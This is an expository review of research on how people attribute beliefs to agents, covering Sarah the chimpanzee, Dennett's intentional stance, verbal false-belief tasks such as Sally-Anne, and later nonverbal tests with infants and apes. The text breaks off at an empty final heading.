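# How people attribute beliefs to agents to explain what they do

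## What it means to attribute a belief, and why false beliefs matter

People usually explain what someone did by citing what that person wanted and what they took to be true. Philosophers call this belief-desire explanation, or folk psychology. Since 1978, psychologists have studied the underlying ability as "theory of mind", which means the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain and predict behaviour.

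Suppose Mara put her car keys in the left kitchen drawer last night, and her brother moved them to the right one while she slept. This morning she opens the left drawer and rummages through it. Anyone who knows about the move can explain what she is doing by saying that she wants her keys and thinks they are in that drawer. This explanation includes a desire to have the keys, a belief about where they are, and a further belief, usually left unstated, that opening a drawer is a way to get at what is in it. The keys' actual location explains why Mara doesn't find them, but not why she looks in the left drawer.

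### Belief, knowledge and ignorance

In this report, the observer is the person who watches and explains behaviour, and the agent is the person, animal, animated figure or machine that produces it. A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and, together with desires, guides action. A belief is false when it does not match the facts, whereas a desire can be unmet but not false. Knowledge is, roughly, true belief held on good grounds, though philosophers still argue about what else it takes. Ignorance is having no belief on the matter.

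People casually say "she didn't know" for both ignorance and false belief, but an observer should expect different things in each case. If Mara had no idea where her keys were, she would try the drawers in any order, or ask. Because she has a false belief, she goes straight to the wrong drawer and is surprised to find it empty.

To call a belief a representation is to say that it has a content (such as that the keys are in the left drawer), that the content may be wrong, and that the agent holds it from a point of view. Because beliefs are held from a point of view, swapping two descriptions of the same person can make a true report of a belief false, even though the swap would be harmless in a plain statement of fact. Suppose Mara believes that her brother is asleep upstairs. He is the person who moved the keys, but she has no idea that anyone moved them, so it does not follow that she believes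 that the person who moved the keys is asleep upstairs. An observer who swapped the descriptions would also make a wrong prediction, expecting Mara to go and wake her brother. The observer therefore has to distinguish the actual kitchen from the kitchen as Mara pictures it, and treat her picture as a representation. Psychologists call this metarepresentation.

### One action, many explanations

Observers can't see beliefs, and Mara's trip to the left drawer fits other explanations. She may know the keys are on the right and want the batteries, which are on the left. Or she may want to miss an appointment and think that pretending to search will excuse her. If an observer assumes a different desire, they can always find a different belief that makes the action sensible.

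The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this point about animals in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (1978). He argued that actions are evidence of what an animal thinks only if we assume something about what it wants, and evidence of what it wants only if we assume something about what it thinks. *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) uses an absurd example to show how freely beliefs and desires can be traded off against each other. When an animal screams at an eagle, the scream alone does not rule out that the animal wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will make it fall dead.

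Other evidence narrows down which beliefs and desires an observer can attribute. Beliefs have to connect with what the animal could see, hear or smell. Basic desires stay fairly constant, and when they change, an observer can usually find out why (the animal was hungry an hour ago and has eaten since). Seeing more than one episode also helps. Suppose an animal gives the same cry on dozens of occasions that share no particular sight, sound or smell, but each time it has evidence of a predator nearby. Then "it thinks there is a predator nearby" unites the episodes more simply than dozens of separate stimulus-response rules could, and Bennett holds that this entitles an observer to attribute the belief. By that standard, an observer could attribute very little to Mara from one trip to a drawer, but a good deal after watching her for a week.

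Explaining actions by beliefs and desires assumes that the agent is rational, in the sense that it does what it thinks will get it what it wants. Without this assumption, no combination of beliefs and desires predicts what the agent will do. But observers do not have to assume perfect rationality. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) says that observers usually start from an ideal agent, which believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, and then assume less rationality as circumstances require. He sets aside the hard question of how much less to assume, which later modellers have tried to answer with probabilities.

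### Sarah and the debate of 1978

The experimental study of these attributions began with a chimpanzee, in Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They coined the term "theory of mind" and chose the word "theory" because mental states are not directly observable and inferences about them serve to predict what others will do.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had been tested in the laboratory almost daily for ten years. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that hung from the ceiling or lay outside the bars. In one tape a box was in his way, and in another the box was full of cement blocks. The trainer paused each tape in its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not cue her. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials,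 and all three errors were on the tape with the cement blocks.

Premack and Woodruff then tested problems that did not involve food. The actor struggled to leave a locked cage, shivered beside a heater that wasn't working, tried to play an unplugged phonograph, or held a hose that wasn't attached to the tap. Sarah made no errors, pairing the key with the cage and a burning wick with the heater. When she had to choose between an intact, a twisted and a broken key, and between similar variants of the other objects, she made one error in eight choices, according to the paper's errata.

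Matching objects by their looks cannot explain Sarah's choices, since a key does not look like a man rattling the bars. She might have been completing sequences familiar from daily life, and the paper concedes that its data cannot rule this out. Its preferred reading is that Sarah attributed to the man both a purpose (he wants the bananas) and knowledge or belief (he knows how to get them). On a more modest reading, which the paper calls empathy, she understood his purpose and then picked what she would do in his place.

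A test with two actors gave evidence against the empathy explanation. For Keith, her favourite trainer, Sarah chose the photograph of a good outcome all eight times. For Bill, whom she did not much like, she did so only twice out of eight, and otherwise chose pictures such as Bill on the floor with cement blocks strewn over him. In a follow-up that roughly controlled for her taste in photographs, she again favoured bad outcomes for Bill, and in nine of twelve choices picked a mishap that belonged to the problem on the tape. So her choices depended on who the actor was. But they look more like wishes than predictions, as Premack and Woodruff partly conceded, and she could wish Bill harm without attributing any belief to him.

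The test that bore most directly on knowledge was inconclusive. Sarah saw a woman and a four-year-old girl attempt the same six tasks, and she chose the correct performance five times out of six for both the woman and the girl. She may not have distinguished what the two knew, or the tasks may have been too easy, since children of four and a half can do all six. The case that she imputed purpose was therefore much stronger than the case that she imputed belief, and the paper speculated that inferences about motivation come before inferences about knowledge, both across species and as children develop.

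The commentators in the same journal issue objected that in every banana tape the actor could see his predicament as well as Sarah could. Whatever he believed about the bananas was presumably true, and Sarah believed it too. An animal that considered only what would get the bananas, and not what the man believed, would have picked the same photographs. Bennett later described how this shortcut might appear in children. A two-year-old predicts what someone will do from what the person wants and what the child itself believes about the world, whereas a five-year-old uses what the person wants and what the child thinks the person believes. Both methods give the same predictions as long as everyone's beliefs are true and shared.

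The remedy is to change the situation without the agent knowing. Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, outlined the test that psychologists now call the false-belief task, according to Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*. An observer sees the agent learn what the situation is, sees it change after the agent leaves, and then has to predict what the agent will do. In Mara's kitchen, an observer who goes by the facts predicts the right-hand drawer, and one who goes by her belief predicts the left. Gilbert Harman, another philosopher among the commentators, proposed the same kind of test, in which a banana is moved from one pot to another while a second chimpanzee is distracted.

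Bennett proposed similar tests for a different reason. He suggested turning the key while the actor is not looking, or sneaking the box away behind a screen. He thought that if experimenters kept varying the evidence Sarah had about the actor's information, any purely behavioural rule that covered her predictions would become dauntingly complex, while a rule that mentioned the actor's beliefs would stay simple. He did not claim that the tests had to involve a false belief. He also rejected the guess that motivation comes first, arguing that Sarah could not use what the actor wanted to predict what he would do unless she had some view of how he took his situation to be.

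The false-belief argument concerns evidence, and it is compatible with observers attributing true beliefs all the time, as they most likely do. When a belief is false, attributing it makes a difference that an experimenter can measure. Even then, a correct prediction does not prove that the observer attributed a belief, because the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" also predicts what Mara will do. A better guide here is Bennett's worry about complexity, which concerns how many such rules the observer would need once the situations vary. Andrews also argues, in *Explaining without language*, that an ape which tried to explain behaviour that makes sense only in terms of beliefs would provide a kind of evidence that predictions alone do not.

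Researchers began running tests with children in 1983. Thirty years after the question was first raised about chimpanzees, Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perception and knowledge of others, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Kano and colleagues (2019) have since challenged the conclusion about false beliefs. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, they reported that apes looked ahead to the place where an actor would mistakenly search, but only if their own experience had taught them that the barrier he stood behind was opaque.

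### The intentional stance

Dennett also had a general account of what observers do when they attribute beliefs. To predict what an alarm clock will do, one can calculate from its materials and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or assume that it will ring when set because someone designed it to (the design stance). If the clock has been pumped full of liquid helium, only the physical stance helps. When something is too complicated to predict in either way in practice, one can take the intentional stance. This means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicting that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. A chess player takes this stance when reasoning that the computer will leave a knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it. The player doesn't need to know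 anything about the program.

The rule is to attribute to an agent every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available, so its beliefs are presumed true by default. If someone watches another person load a gun and later says "I didn't know it was loaded", people don't believe them. A false belief needs a particular history, which Dennett calls a "special genealogy", made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly believe something because Jones told him so, while being right that Jones said it and that Jones is no fool. Mara's error has a similar history, since she remembers correctly where she put the keys. If an observer can find no such history, the attribution itself becomes doubtful. Dennett describes a man who called a biologist from a bar to ask whether rabbits are birds, and who swore and hung up when he heard that they are not. It would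 take some explaining before anyone accepted that he really believed they were.

There are two opposing views of whether an agent that the intentional stance predicts well really has beliefs. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can guess at more or less accurately. On the other, it is like having style, and the answer depends on who is asking. Dennett tries to keep something of both. He says that any system for which the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense. People are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it works is objective. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, complained that looser statements of this kind had made it seem up to us whether to describe people, thermostats and lecterns as having beliefs.

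Dennett himself raises the lectern as a problem for the intentional stance. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, the stance predicts that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that this prediction tells us nothing we did not already know, because we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The thermostat is a harder case, because he is willing to grant it something like a belief that the room is too cold. If the same device is connected to a water tank, though, the "belief" is about water. If it can also see people shivering, knows some geography and has to buy fuel, its states could be about fewer things other than a room's warmth. Dennett sees only a difference of degree between the thermostat and a person, though a very large one. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is a discovery about belief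 or a reason to want a stricter definition.

Dennett's best argument that the pattern is real uses imaginary Martians who can predict the motion of every particle. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords without considering what he believes. Dennett holds that they would still miss something real, which is that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

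A pattern in behaviour need not have a matching pattern in the brain, however. Dennett regarded the behavioural pattern as established beyond doubt. He thought it probably true, in some version, that each belief corresponds to an inner state with parts arranged much like the words of a sentence, but he called the grounds for this "not overwhelming". The difference between the two claims hardly matters for Mara, but it does for a man who deceives himself. A strong realist says that there is a fact about what he believes, which we miss when we take the stance, whereas Dennett says there may be no such fact. They would also disagree about a machine that always behaved as if it held a belief but had nothing inside it corresponding to that belief, a possibility that people now raise about chatbots.

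Researchers can study how people attribute mental states to agents without settling whether those agents really have minds, as long as they keep the questions separate. Thellman and Ziemke distinguish whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to robots, and whether ascribing them helps with prediction. Viewers explain that Donald Duck is furious at two chipmunks because the chipmunks are stealing popcorn, but nobody supposes that Donald has a mind. Similarly, a person may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind when a researcher asks directly.

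## Verbal false-belief tasks and the theories they tested, 1983–2003

Five years after the debate about Sarah, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the commentators' proposal into a test for children. Their paper, *Beliefs about beliefs* (1983), shares its title with Dennett's commentary, and its story works like the one about Mara's keys. A boy, Maxi, puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for the chocolate.

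Wimmer and Perner showed two stories of this kind to children aged three to nine. PsychTable, an online catalogue of psychological traits, reprints the abstract with the results in its entry *Theory of Mind*. None of the children aged three to four pointed to the original location in both stories, while 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did. Forgetting explains few of the mistakes, since children aged four to six who answered wrongly had forgotten the object's original location only about 20% of the time.

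The stories then continued with the main character wanting either to tell a friend the truth about where the object was or to send a rival to the wrong place. Someone in Maxi's position who wants to deceive will name the drawer, because he thinks it is empty, and will accidentally tell the truth. Children who had predicted his search correctly also got this right 85% of the time. This is good evidence that they were reasoning from his belief, because the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" doesn't predict where he would send a rival.

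### Sally, Anne and the tube of sweets

Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story in 1985 to give it to autistic children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble, then asks two control questions to check that the child knows where the marble really is and remembers where it was at first.

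Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) tested 20 autistic children with an average age of about twelve, 14 children with Down's syndrome who averaged about eleven, and 27 typically developing children who averaged about four and a half. Every child answered the control questions correctly. The belief question asked where Sally would look for her marble, which had been moved while she was away. Twenty-three of the 27 typically developing children and 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome passed. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed, all by pointing to where the marble really was, although the autistic group had the highest average mental age.

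The unexpected-contents task, which Wimmer and Perner developed with other colleagues in 1986 and 1987, gives the child a false belief too. The experimenter shows the child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. After the child says "Smarties", the experimenter opens the tube to show that it contains pencils, then closes it. The experimenter then asks what someone who has not looked inside will think is in the tube. Three-year-olds typically answer "pencils". They also tend to say that they themselves thought there were pencils in the tube, and many answer "pencils" even when asked what they said a few seconds earlier.

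### The meta-analysis of 2001

By the late 1990s there were hundreds of results, and they seemed to conflict. Some researchers reported that three-year-olds passed if the task was simpler, and others doubted that performance changed sharply with age. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies with 591 conditions and more than 4,000 children. Its main analysis used 362 conditions in which children judged someone else's belief, few children had dropped out, and nearly all had passed the control questions.

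Age had a large effect. If *p* is the proportion of correct answers, the line that fits best is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months.

The left side is zero when children are right half the time, which happens at 44 months. With each further year, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by 2.94, so the formula predicts about 75% correct at 56 months. Almost all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children of 41 months and under did significantly worse than chance. They consistently chose the object's real location, so they were not just confused about the question. From 48 months, children did significantly better than chance.

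Many differences between the tasks turned out not to matter. Children did equally well whether the agent was a doll, a drawing or a real person, and whether the experimenter asked where the agent would look, what he would think or what he would say. The Maxi and Smarties types of task were equally hard, and early studies gave the same results as later ones. Four changes did help:

| Change to the task | Increase in the odds of a correct answer | Correct at 44 months, if 50% without the change |
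|---|---|---|
| The object is no longer there (someone has eaten it, for example) | 2.17 times | 68% |
| The child makes the crucial change, such as moving the object | 1.96 times | 66% |
| The experimenter states or pictures the agent's belief | 1.92 times | 66% |
| Someone makes the change in order to trick the agent | 1.90 times | 66% |

Performance also varied by country. At the age when American children answered correctly 50% of the time, Australian children did so 69% of the time and Japanese children 40%. But performance improved with age in much the same way everywhere, including among Baka hunter-gatherers in Africa and Quechua speakers in Peru.

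Wellman and colleagues used these results to test whether three-year-olds already understand false beliefs but fail because the task keeps them from showing it. If so, an easier task should help younger children more than older ones and bring them above chance. The four changes instead helped children of all ages about equally. Only one change interacted with age, and contrary to the prediction, it favored older children. Asking where Maxi will look *first* helped them but not the youngest. When the statistical model combined the most helpful conditions, it predicted above-chance performance only from 40 months.

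That last result is partly an extrapolation, because no study had made all four changes at once. Jacqueline Woolley came closest, combining three of them in an experiment with children averaging 39 months, who got only 14 of 38 questions right. Children of 30 and 36 months did do very well in two conditions where Cookie Monster said he thought his cookie was in the red box and the experimenter immediately asked where he thought it was. But a child could pass by repeating his words. In another experiment, though, three-year-olds did not repeat what they had heard. A girl called Ellie told them she thought a cup was white, and they still said she thought it was blue, its actual color.

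### Predicting an action and explaining one

If the experimenter says that Maxi thinks his chocolate is in the cupboard, the child only has to predict what Maxi will do. In the original task, the child also has to infer Maxi's belief from what he saw. Explaining an action requires reasoning in the opposite direction, from where Maxi looks for the chocolate to what he must believe.

Wellman and Bartsch (1988), in *Young children's reasoning about beliefs*, set out the chain of causes that people use to predict and explain actions. Perception produces beliefs, while bodily states and basic emotions produce desires. Beliefs and desires together produce actions, which lead to reactions such as surprise. A child might be able to reason from beliefs to actions but not from actions back to beliefs, or the reverse. A test of prediction therefore does not settle how well children explain actions,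 although most everyday talk about beliefs is meant to explain what people do.

In 1989, Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman asked children to explain actions based on false beliefs. They showed children an empty Band-Aid box and told them that a puppet called Bill had a cut and wanted a Band-Aid. Bill looked in the empty box, and the experimenter asked why. In another story, Jane looked for her kitten under the piano when it was under a chair. About two-thirds of three-year-olds seemed to mention a false belief in their explanations, such as that Jane thought the kitten was under the piano. Only 31% correctly predicted such an action.

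Explanation could plausibly come first. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that children assume by default that people will act correctly, and a search in the wrong place shows them that the assumption is wrong in this case. But many of the good explanations came only after a prompt. If a child couldn't say why Bill was looking in the box, the experimenter asked, "what does Bill think?" Perner, Lang and Kloo (2002), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, point out that a child could answer "Band-Aids" because Bill wants Band-Aids, or because the box suggests nothing else. When other experimenters put rocks in the box, children no longer explained better than they predicted. Without the prompt, about as many children explained correctly as predicted correctly.

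Elizabeth Robinson and Peter Mitchell tried to avoid the problem by using identical twins. The twins put a ball in a box, one of them leaves, and the other moves the ball to a second box. Later they return and go to different boxes. The child has to decide whether one twin went to the empty box because he had left early or because he had stayed and played with the ball. In one experiment, 67% chose correctly, whereas only 15% predicted correctly in an ordinary task.

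Guessing can account for most of this 52-point difference. A child who doesn't understand false beliefs will usually get the prediction wrong, by naming the real location, but will choose the right one of two explanations half the time. Perner and colleagues calculated that if 15% understood and the other 85% guessed, 57.5% would choose correctly, only 9.5 percentage points below the observed 67%. Their calculation understates the advantage for explanation, because it counts some children as both understanding and guessing. If *u* is the proportion who understand and everyone else guesses, then *u* + (1 − *u*)/2 = 0.67, so *u* is 34%, or 19 points above the prediction score.

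They then gave both kinds of task to 56 children in Salzburg, aged three to six. Of the 27 who got both predictions right, 26 chose the right explanation in at least two of three stories. Those who got both predictions wrong chose the right explanation about as often as they would have by guessing. When children had to explain in their own words, 12 made at least one correct prediction without giving any correct explanation, and only 4 did the reverse. So explanation does not seem to be the easier task. Bartsch (1998), in *False belief prediction and explanation*, had earlier questioned similar results from Wimmer and Heinz Mayringer and defended the theoretical importance of comparing the two tasks. Wimmer and Mayringer (1998), in *False belief prediction and explanation*, answered her in the same journal issue.

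### Children revise a theory

The psychologists Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and Josef Perner held that children's understanding of the mind is something like a theory, a connected set of ideas that they revise as they learn. On this view, usually called "theory-theory", a child who predicts that Maxi will go to the drawer is applying an earlier theory, in which people go where the things they want are.

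Wellman and Woolley (1990) called that earlier theory a "simple desire psychology". They reported in *From simple desires to ordinary beliefs* that two-year-olds could predict actions from what an agent wanted before they could reason about beliefs. To understand a simple desire, a child only has to connect a person with a thing or situation in the world. Understanding a false belief also requires metarepresentation. Gopnik described a shift "to a representational model of the mind" at about four.

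According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, even three-year-olds are surprisingly good at distinguishing a thought about a dog from a real dog. Theory-theorists can accept this, since they think children only later come to understand how beliefs can misrepresent the world and still guide action.

The age curve is the main evidence for this theory. Children go from systematically wrong to systematically right across very different materials and questions, as they should if their concept of belief is changing. The meta-analysis also found that children judged their own past false beliefs no better than other people's. This is surprising if they can simply look inward and report what they thought, but not if they apply the same immature theory to themselves. The comparison may need refining, and Sobel's *Growing out of your own mind* re-examines whether the difference between self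 and other changes as children develop.

### A mechanism limited by selection

Alan Leslie (2000) asked how children could learn about unobservable mental states if they could not already attend to them. He proposed that a specialised mechanism, which he called the Theory of Mind Mechanism, develops early and lets a child attend to someone's behaviour and infer the mental state behind it.

Leslie drew the idea from pretend play, which Frith recalls as his particular contribution to the work on the Sally–Anne test. When a mother holds a banana to her ear and talks into it, a two-year-old who is to understand her has to represent that she is pretending that this banana is a telephone, without coming to believe that bananas are telephones. Leslie called this kind of structure an M-representation. It connects an agent, an attitude such as pretending or believing, a thing in the world, and what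 the agent pretends or believes about it. Leslie thought that if two-year-olds can form such structures for pretence, they need not construct the idea of belief from nothing at four.

Leslie therefore needed another explanation of why three-year-olds fail. In Leslie (1994) and later work, he held, as Dennett did, that people presume beliefs to be true by default. When a child thinks about Sally, the mechanism can supply both "she thinks it is in the basket" and "she thinks it is in the box", but the second is the default because it matches the object's actual location. A separate process, the Selection Processor, has to inhibit that default. In three-year-olds this process is too weak for the standard task, but less inhibition is needed when the object is removed or the facts are otherwise made less prominent.

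The best evidence for a dedicated mechanism comes from research on autism, particularly from a control task that Deborah Zaitchik introduced in 1990. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, in which the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe discusses the Sally–Anne study, explains the task. Sally puts a ball in the basket and takes a Polaroid photograph of it. Anne moves the ball to the box. Before seeing the photograph, the child has to say where the ball will be in it. Like the Sally–Anne task, this false-photograph task requires the child to keep an outdated representation apart from the present facts, but it doesn't require the child to work out anyone's false belief.

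*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) reports that older autistic children who fail the false-belief task usually pass the false-photograph task. A general inability to follow the story or ignore the present situation therefore cannot explain their failure. Leslie would expect this difference if the specialised mechanism were impaired.

Wellman and colleagues concluded that their age curve was evidence against Leslie's account of typical development, since easier tasks did not reveal understanding in the youngest children. Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta-Analysis*, replied that the meta-analysis was a useful guide to method but did not advance theory about the mechanisms. They have a point, because if the selection process itself strengthens between three and five, performance will rise with age, and an easier task may raise it by a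 similar amount at every age. The meta-analysis is better evidence against the view that one badly designed question hides a complete understanding than against Leslie's view.

Perner and colleagues had more direct evidence about inhibition. They had children sort cards by colour and then by a new rule, such as shape. Many of the younger children went on sorting by colour. Performance on the new rule correlated at 0.65 both with false-belief predictions and with the choice of explanations in the twin stories. Controlling for age, vocabulary and memory of the story reduced the correlations to 0.40 and 0.47. In the twin stories, children who did not understand false beliefs were not drawn towards one wrong answer, so a shared need to suppress the object's real location can hardly explain why both tasks correlated with card sorting.

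The link between false-belief understanding and executive function is well established. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, found a moderate association across 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six, and it was similar in different cultures. The link may exist because self-control helps children learn about beliefs, because understanding minds helps them control themselves, or because both depend on another ability. A correlation measured at one age cannot show which of these explanations is right.

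Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, says that both sides remained entrenched after the meta-analysis. Later reports that infants pass nonverbal tests favoured Leslie's side, but anyone who thinks infants understand beliefs still has to explain why three-year-olds fail the verbal ones.

### Simulating the other person

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris proposed simulation theory, which holds that observers often don't need a theory of how beliefs cause actions, because they can use their own ability to make decisions. To predict what Maxi will do, an observer imagines wanting the chocolate and having seen only what he saw. The observer then decides where to look from that imagined position, without acting on the decision, and expects Maxi to look there. In Goldman's version, the observer recognises the resulting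 mental state by introspection and attributes it to Maxi, whereas Gordon thought an observer could take another person's point of view without first identifying any state of their own.

A simulation goes wrong if the observer's own knowledge leaks into it. Harris used this to explain why children find false beliefs hard. Imagining a person with a different desire means setting aside what you want, but imagining a person with a false belief also means setting aside what you know. This predicts three-year-olds' typical error, which is to answer with their own knowledge. Adults also sometimes project what they know onto others.

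Some of the most suggestive evidence for simulation comes from a task that doesn't ask about beliefs. Kevin Riggs and colleagues told children about an object that an event had moved, and asked where it would be if the event had not happened. Younger children did badly on this task, as they do on false-belief tasks. A child who cannot imagine the chocolate still in the cupboard will struggle to take Maxi's perspective. But Leslie could also cite this result, since answering correctly requires the child to select something other than the present facts.

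Simulation theory is harder to refute with an experimental result. People often predict that others will behave differently from how they themselves behave in the same situation. A theory-theorist can say that these people are applying a mistaken theory, but a simulation theorist can answer that they used the wrong pretended beliefs or desires in the simulation. Perner, who opposed simulation theory, agreed that most of the available evidence was inconclusive for this reason. Children's errors about their own past beliefs are a problem for theories that rely on introspection, but a simulation theorist can reply that the belief is gone by the time the experimenter asks about it, so the child has to simulate an earlier self and finds this as hard as simulating Maxi.

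### Bloom and German's objections

Paul Bloom and Tim German gave two reasons to stop treating the false-belief task as *the* test of theory of mind: children can fail it even if they understand belief, and they may know a great deal about minds even if they don't understand false belief.

To pass the Sally–Anne task, a child has to follow two characters, work out what Sally could not have seen, remember two locations and realise that the question is where she *will* look, not where she should. Control questions show that three-year-olds can do some of this, but not that they can do it all at once while the marble's real location competes for their attention. Typically developing three-year-olds also fail the false-photograph task, and even a version that needs no representation, called the "screens task". The experimenter puts a marble in a box, then hides the box and a basket behind a screen.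 Copies of both stand in front of the screen, and the experimenter puts a second marble in the copied box and moves it to the copied basket. When asked where the marble behind the screen is, three-year-olds go by what they have just seen in front of it. Older autistic children pass both the photograph and screens tasks, so one can conclude that they have a specific problem with false beliefs, but one can't conclude this about three-year-olds.

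Defenders of the task can reply that children may fail the two tasks for different reasons. When three- and four-year-olds took matched versions of the belief and photograph tasks, their average scores were equal, but individual children's scores on the two were not substantially correlated. Drawing attention to the back of the photograph improved answers about the photograph, while drawing attention to the person with the false belief did not help. In the meta-analysis, when the object was gone and its location could no longer compete as an answer, the youngest children improved only to the level of guessing. Removing the object eliminates one source of difficulty, but children still have to follow the story and reason about something false.

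Bloom and German's other objection is that children too young to pass the false-belief task already understand a good deal about minds. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, sometimes with their parent there and sometimes not. When they later asked for help, they named the toy and gestured towards it more often if their parent had not seen where it went. Young children also understand pretence, follow people's gaze and copy what someone was trying to do. Bloom and German add that three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the task but are "nothing like" each other socially, so it is misleading to describe both groups as lacking a theory of mind.

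This is persuasive against the broader claims that some researchers made, but Wellman and colleagues claimed only that younger children do not understand mental states as representations, not that they know nothing about mental states. Gopnik allowed that some three-year-olds might have "fragile and fragmentary" understanding of false beliefs under some conditions. Bloom and German wanted to keep the task for other purposes. They thought that passing it was informative even if failing it was not, and wrote that it would be "big news" if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed.

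### False photographs and brain imaging

Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher used the photograph control with adults in *People thinking about thinking people* (2003). Participants in a brain scanner read short stories about a person whose belief had become false and stories about a photograph or other physical representation that no longer matched the facts. Adults find both kinds of story easy, so the study compared brain activity instead of accuracy. If the brain handled all outdated representations in the same way, both kinds of story should produce similar activity.

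Saxe and Kanwisher found that a region at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, above and behind the ear, responded more to stories about false beliefs than to other stories that involved a mismatch with reality. Because the belief stories also contained people, they then compared stories about people's mental states with descriptions of people's physical appearance. The region responded more to the mental states, and it responded no more to descriptions of people's appearance than to descriptions of objects. Neither the presence of a person nor a mismatch with reality was enough to explain the response.

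The photograph is an imperfect match for a false belief, because it correctly shows where the ball was when Sally took it, whereas her belief is wrong about where the ball is now. A signpost turned to point the wrong way would be a closer match. Jason Mitchell also reported in 2008 that part of the same region responds when people redirect their attention, even if they are not thinking about anyone's mind, so it may not be specific to beliefs. And since the participants were adults, their brains' different responses to beliefs and photographs could come from a mechanism present from infancy or from years of practice in explaining what people do.

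## Tests without words and the attempts to repeat them, 2005–2026

Bloom and German wrote in 2000 that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed a false-belief task. In *Do 15-month-old infants understand false beliefs?* (2005), Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon concluded that they do. They acted out the events in front of the infants and timed how long the infants looked, without telling a story or asking a question.

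The infants watched a woman put a toy slice of watermelon into one of two boxes and later reach into that box. In one version, the toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it, which left her with a false belief about where it was. Infants then looked longer if she reached into the box that held the toy than if she reached into the empty one. When she had seen the toy move, the pattern reversed. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants had expected her to search where she believed the toy was.

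Looking time shows that infants distinguish two events, but not why. Because experimenters measure it after the agent has acted, it also can't show that an infant predicted the action.

### Looking before someone acts

Anticipatory looking comes closer to showing a prediction, because the observer looks towards where the agent is about to act. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) describes how Wendy Clements and Josef Perner used this measure in 1994 with a story about a mouse called Sam. Sam's home had two exits, with a container in front of each. Sam thought his cheese was still in the first container, but the children knew it was now in the second. When they heard that Sam would soon come out to look for it, most young three-year-olds looked at the first exit, but when the experimenter asked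 where he would come out, they said the second. Clements and Perner found no sign of the effect in children under three.

In *Action anticipation through attribution of false belief by 2-year-olds*, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007) tested children of about 25 months without telling them a story or asking them a question. The children watched films of a woman behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A bear puppet put a ball in one box and left. The windows lit up, a chime sounded, and the woman reached through the window above the ball. Two films like this taught the children that she wanted the ball and that the light and chime meant she was about to reach. In the test film, she turned away when a phone rang, and the puppet took the ball out of the scene. When she turned back, the windows lit up again and an eye tracker recorded where the child looked.

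Half of the 20 children in the analysis saw the woman watch the ball move from the left box to the right one before she turned away. The other half saw the ball move while she was turned away. Looking at the ball's last location would be correct only for the first group, and looking at its first location would be correct only for the second. Most of the 20 looked at the correct window. Researchers have since used the method with older children, adults, monkeys and apes, and with robots as the agents.

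In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a person in an ape costume attacking a man and then hiding in one of two haystacks. While the man was away fetching a stick, the attacker ran off. The man then came back, ready to hit a haystack. In a second experiment, the attacker stole an object, hid it in one of two boxes and then removed it. Across the two experiments, the apes tended to look first at the place where the man wrongly believed the attacker or object to be, although they had seen that both hiding places were now empty.

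An ape could also do this by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Kano's later experiment with the opaque barrier makes a purely behavioural rule less plausible, because the apes had to use their own experience of the barrier to work out what the man could see. But an ape may be able to work out what someone can see without attributing beliefs to them.

### A bystander's belief and an adult's reaction time

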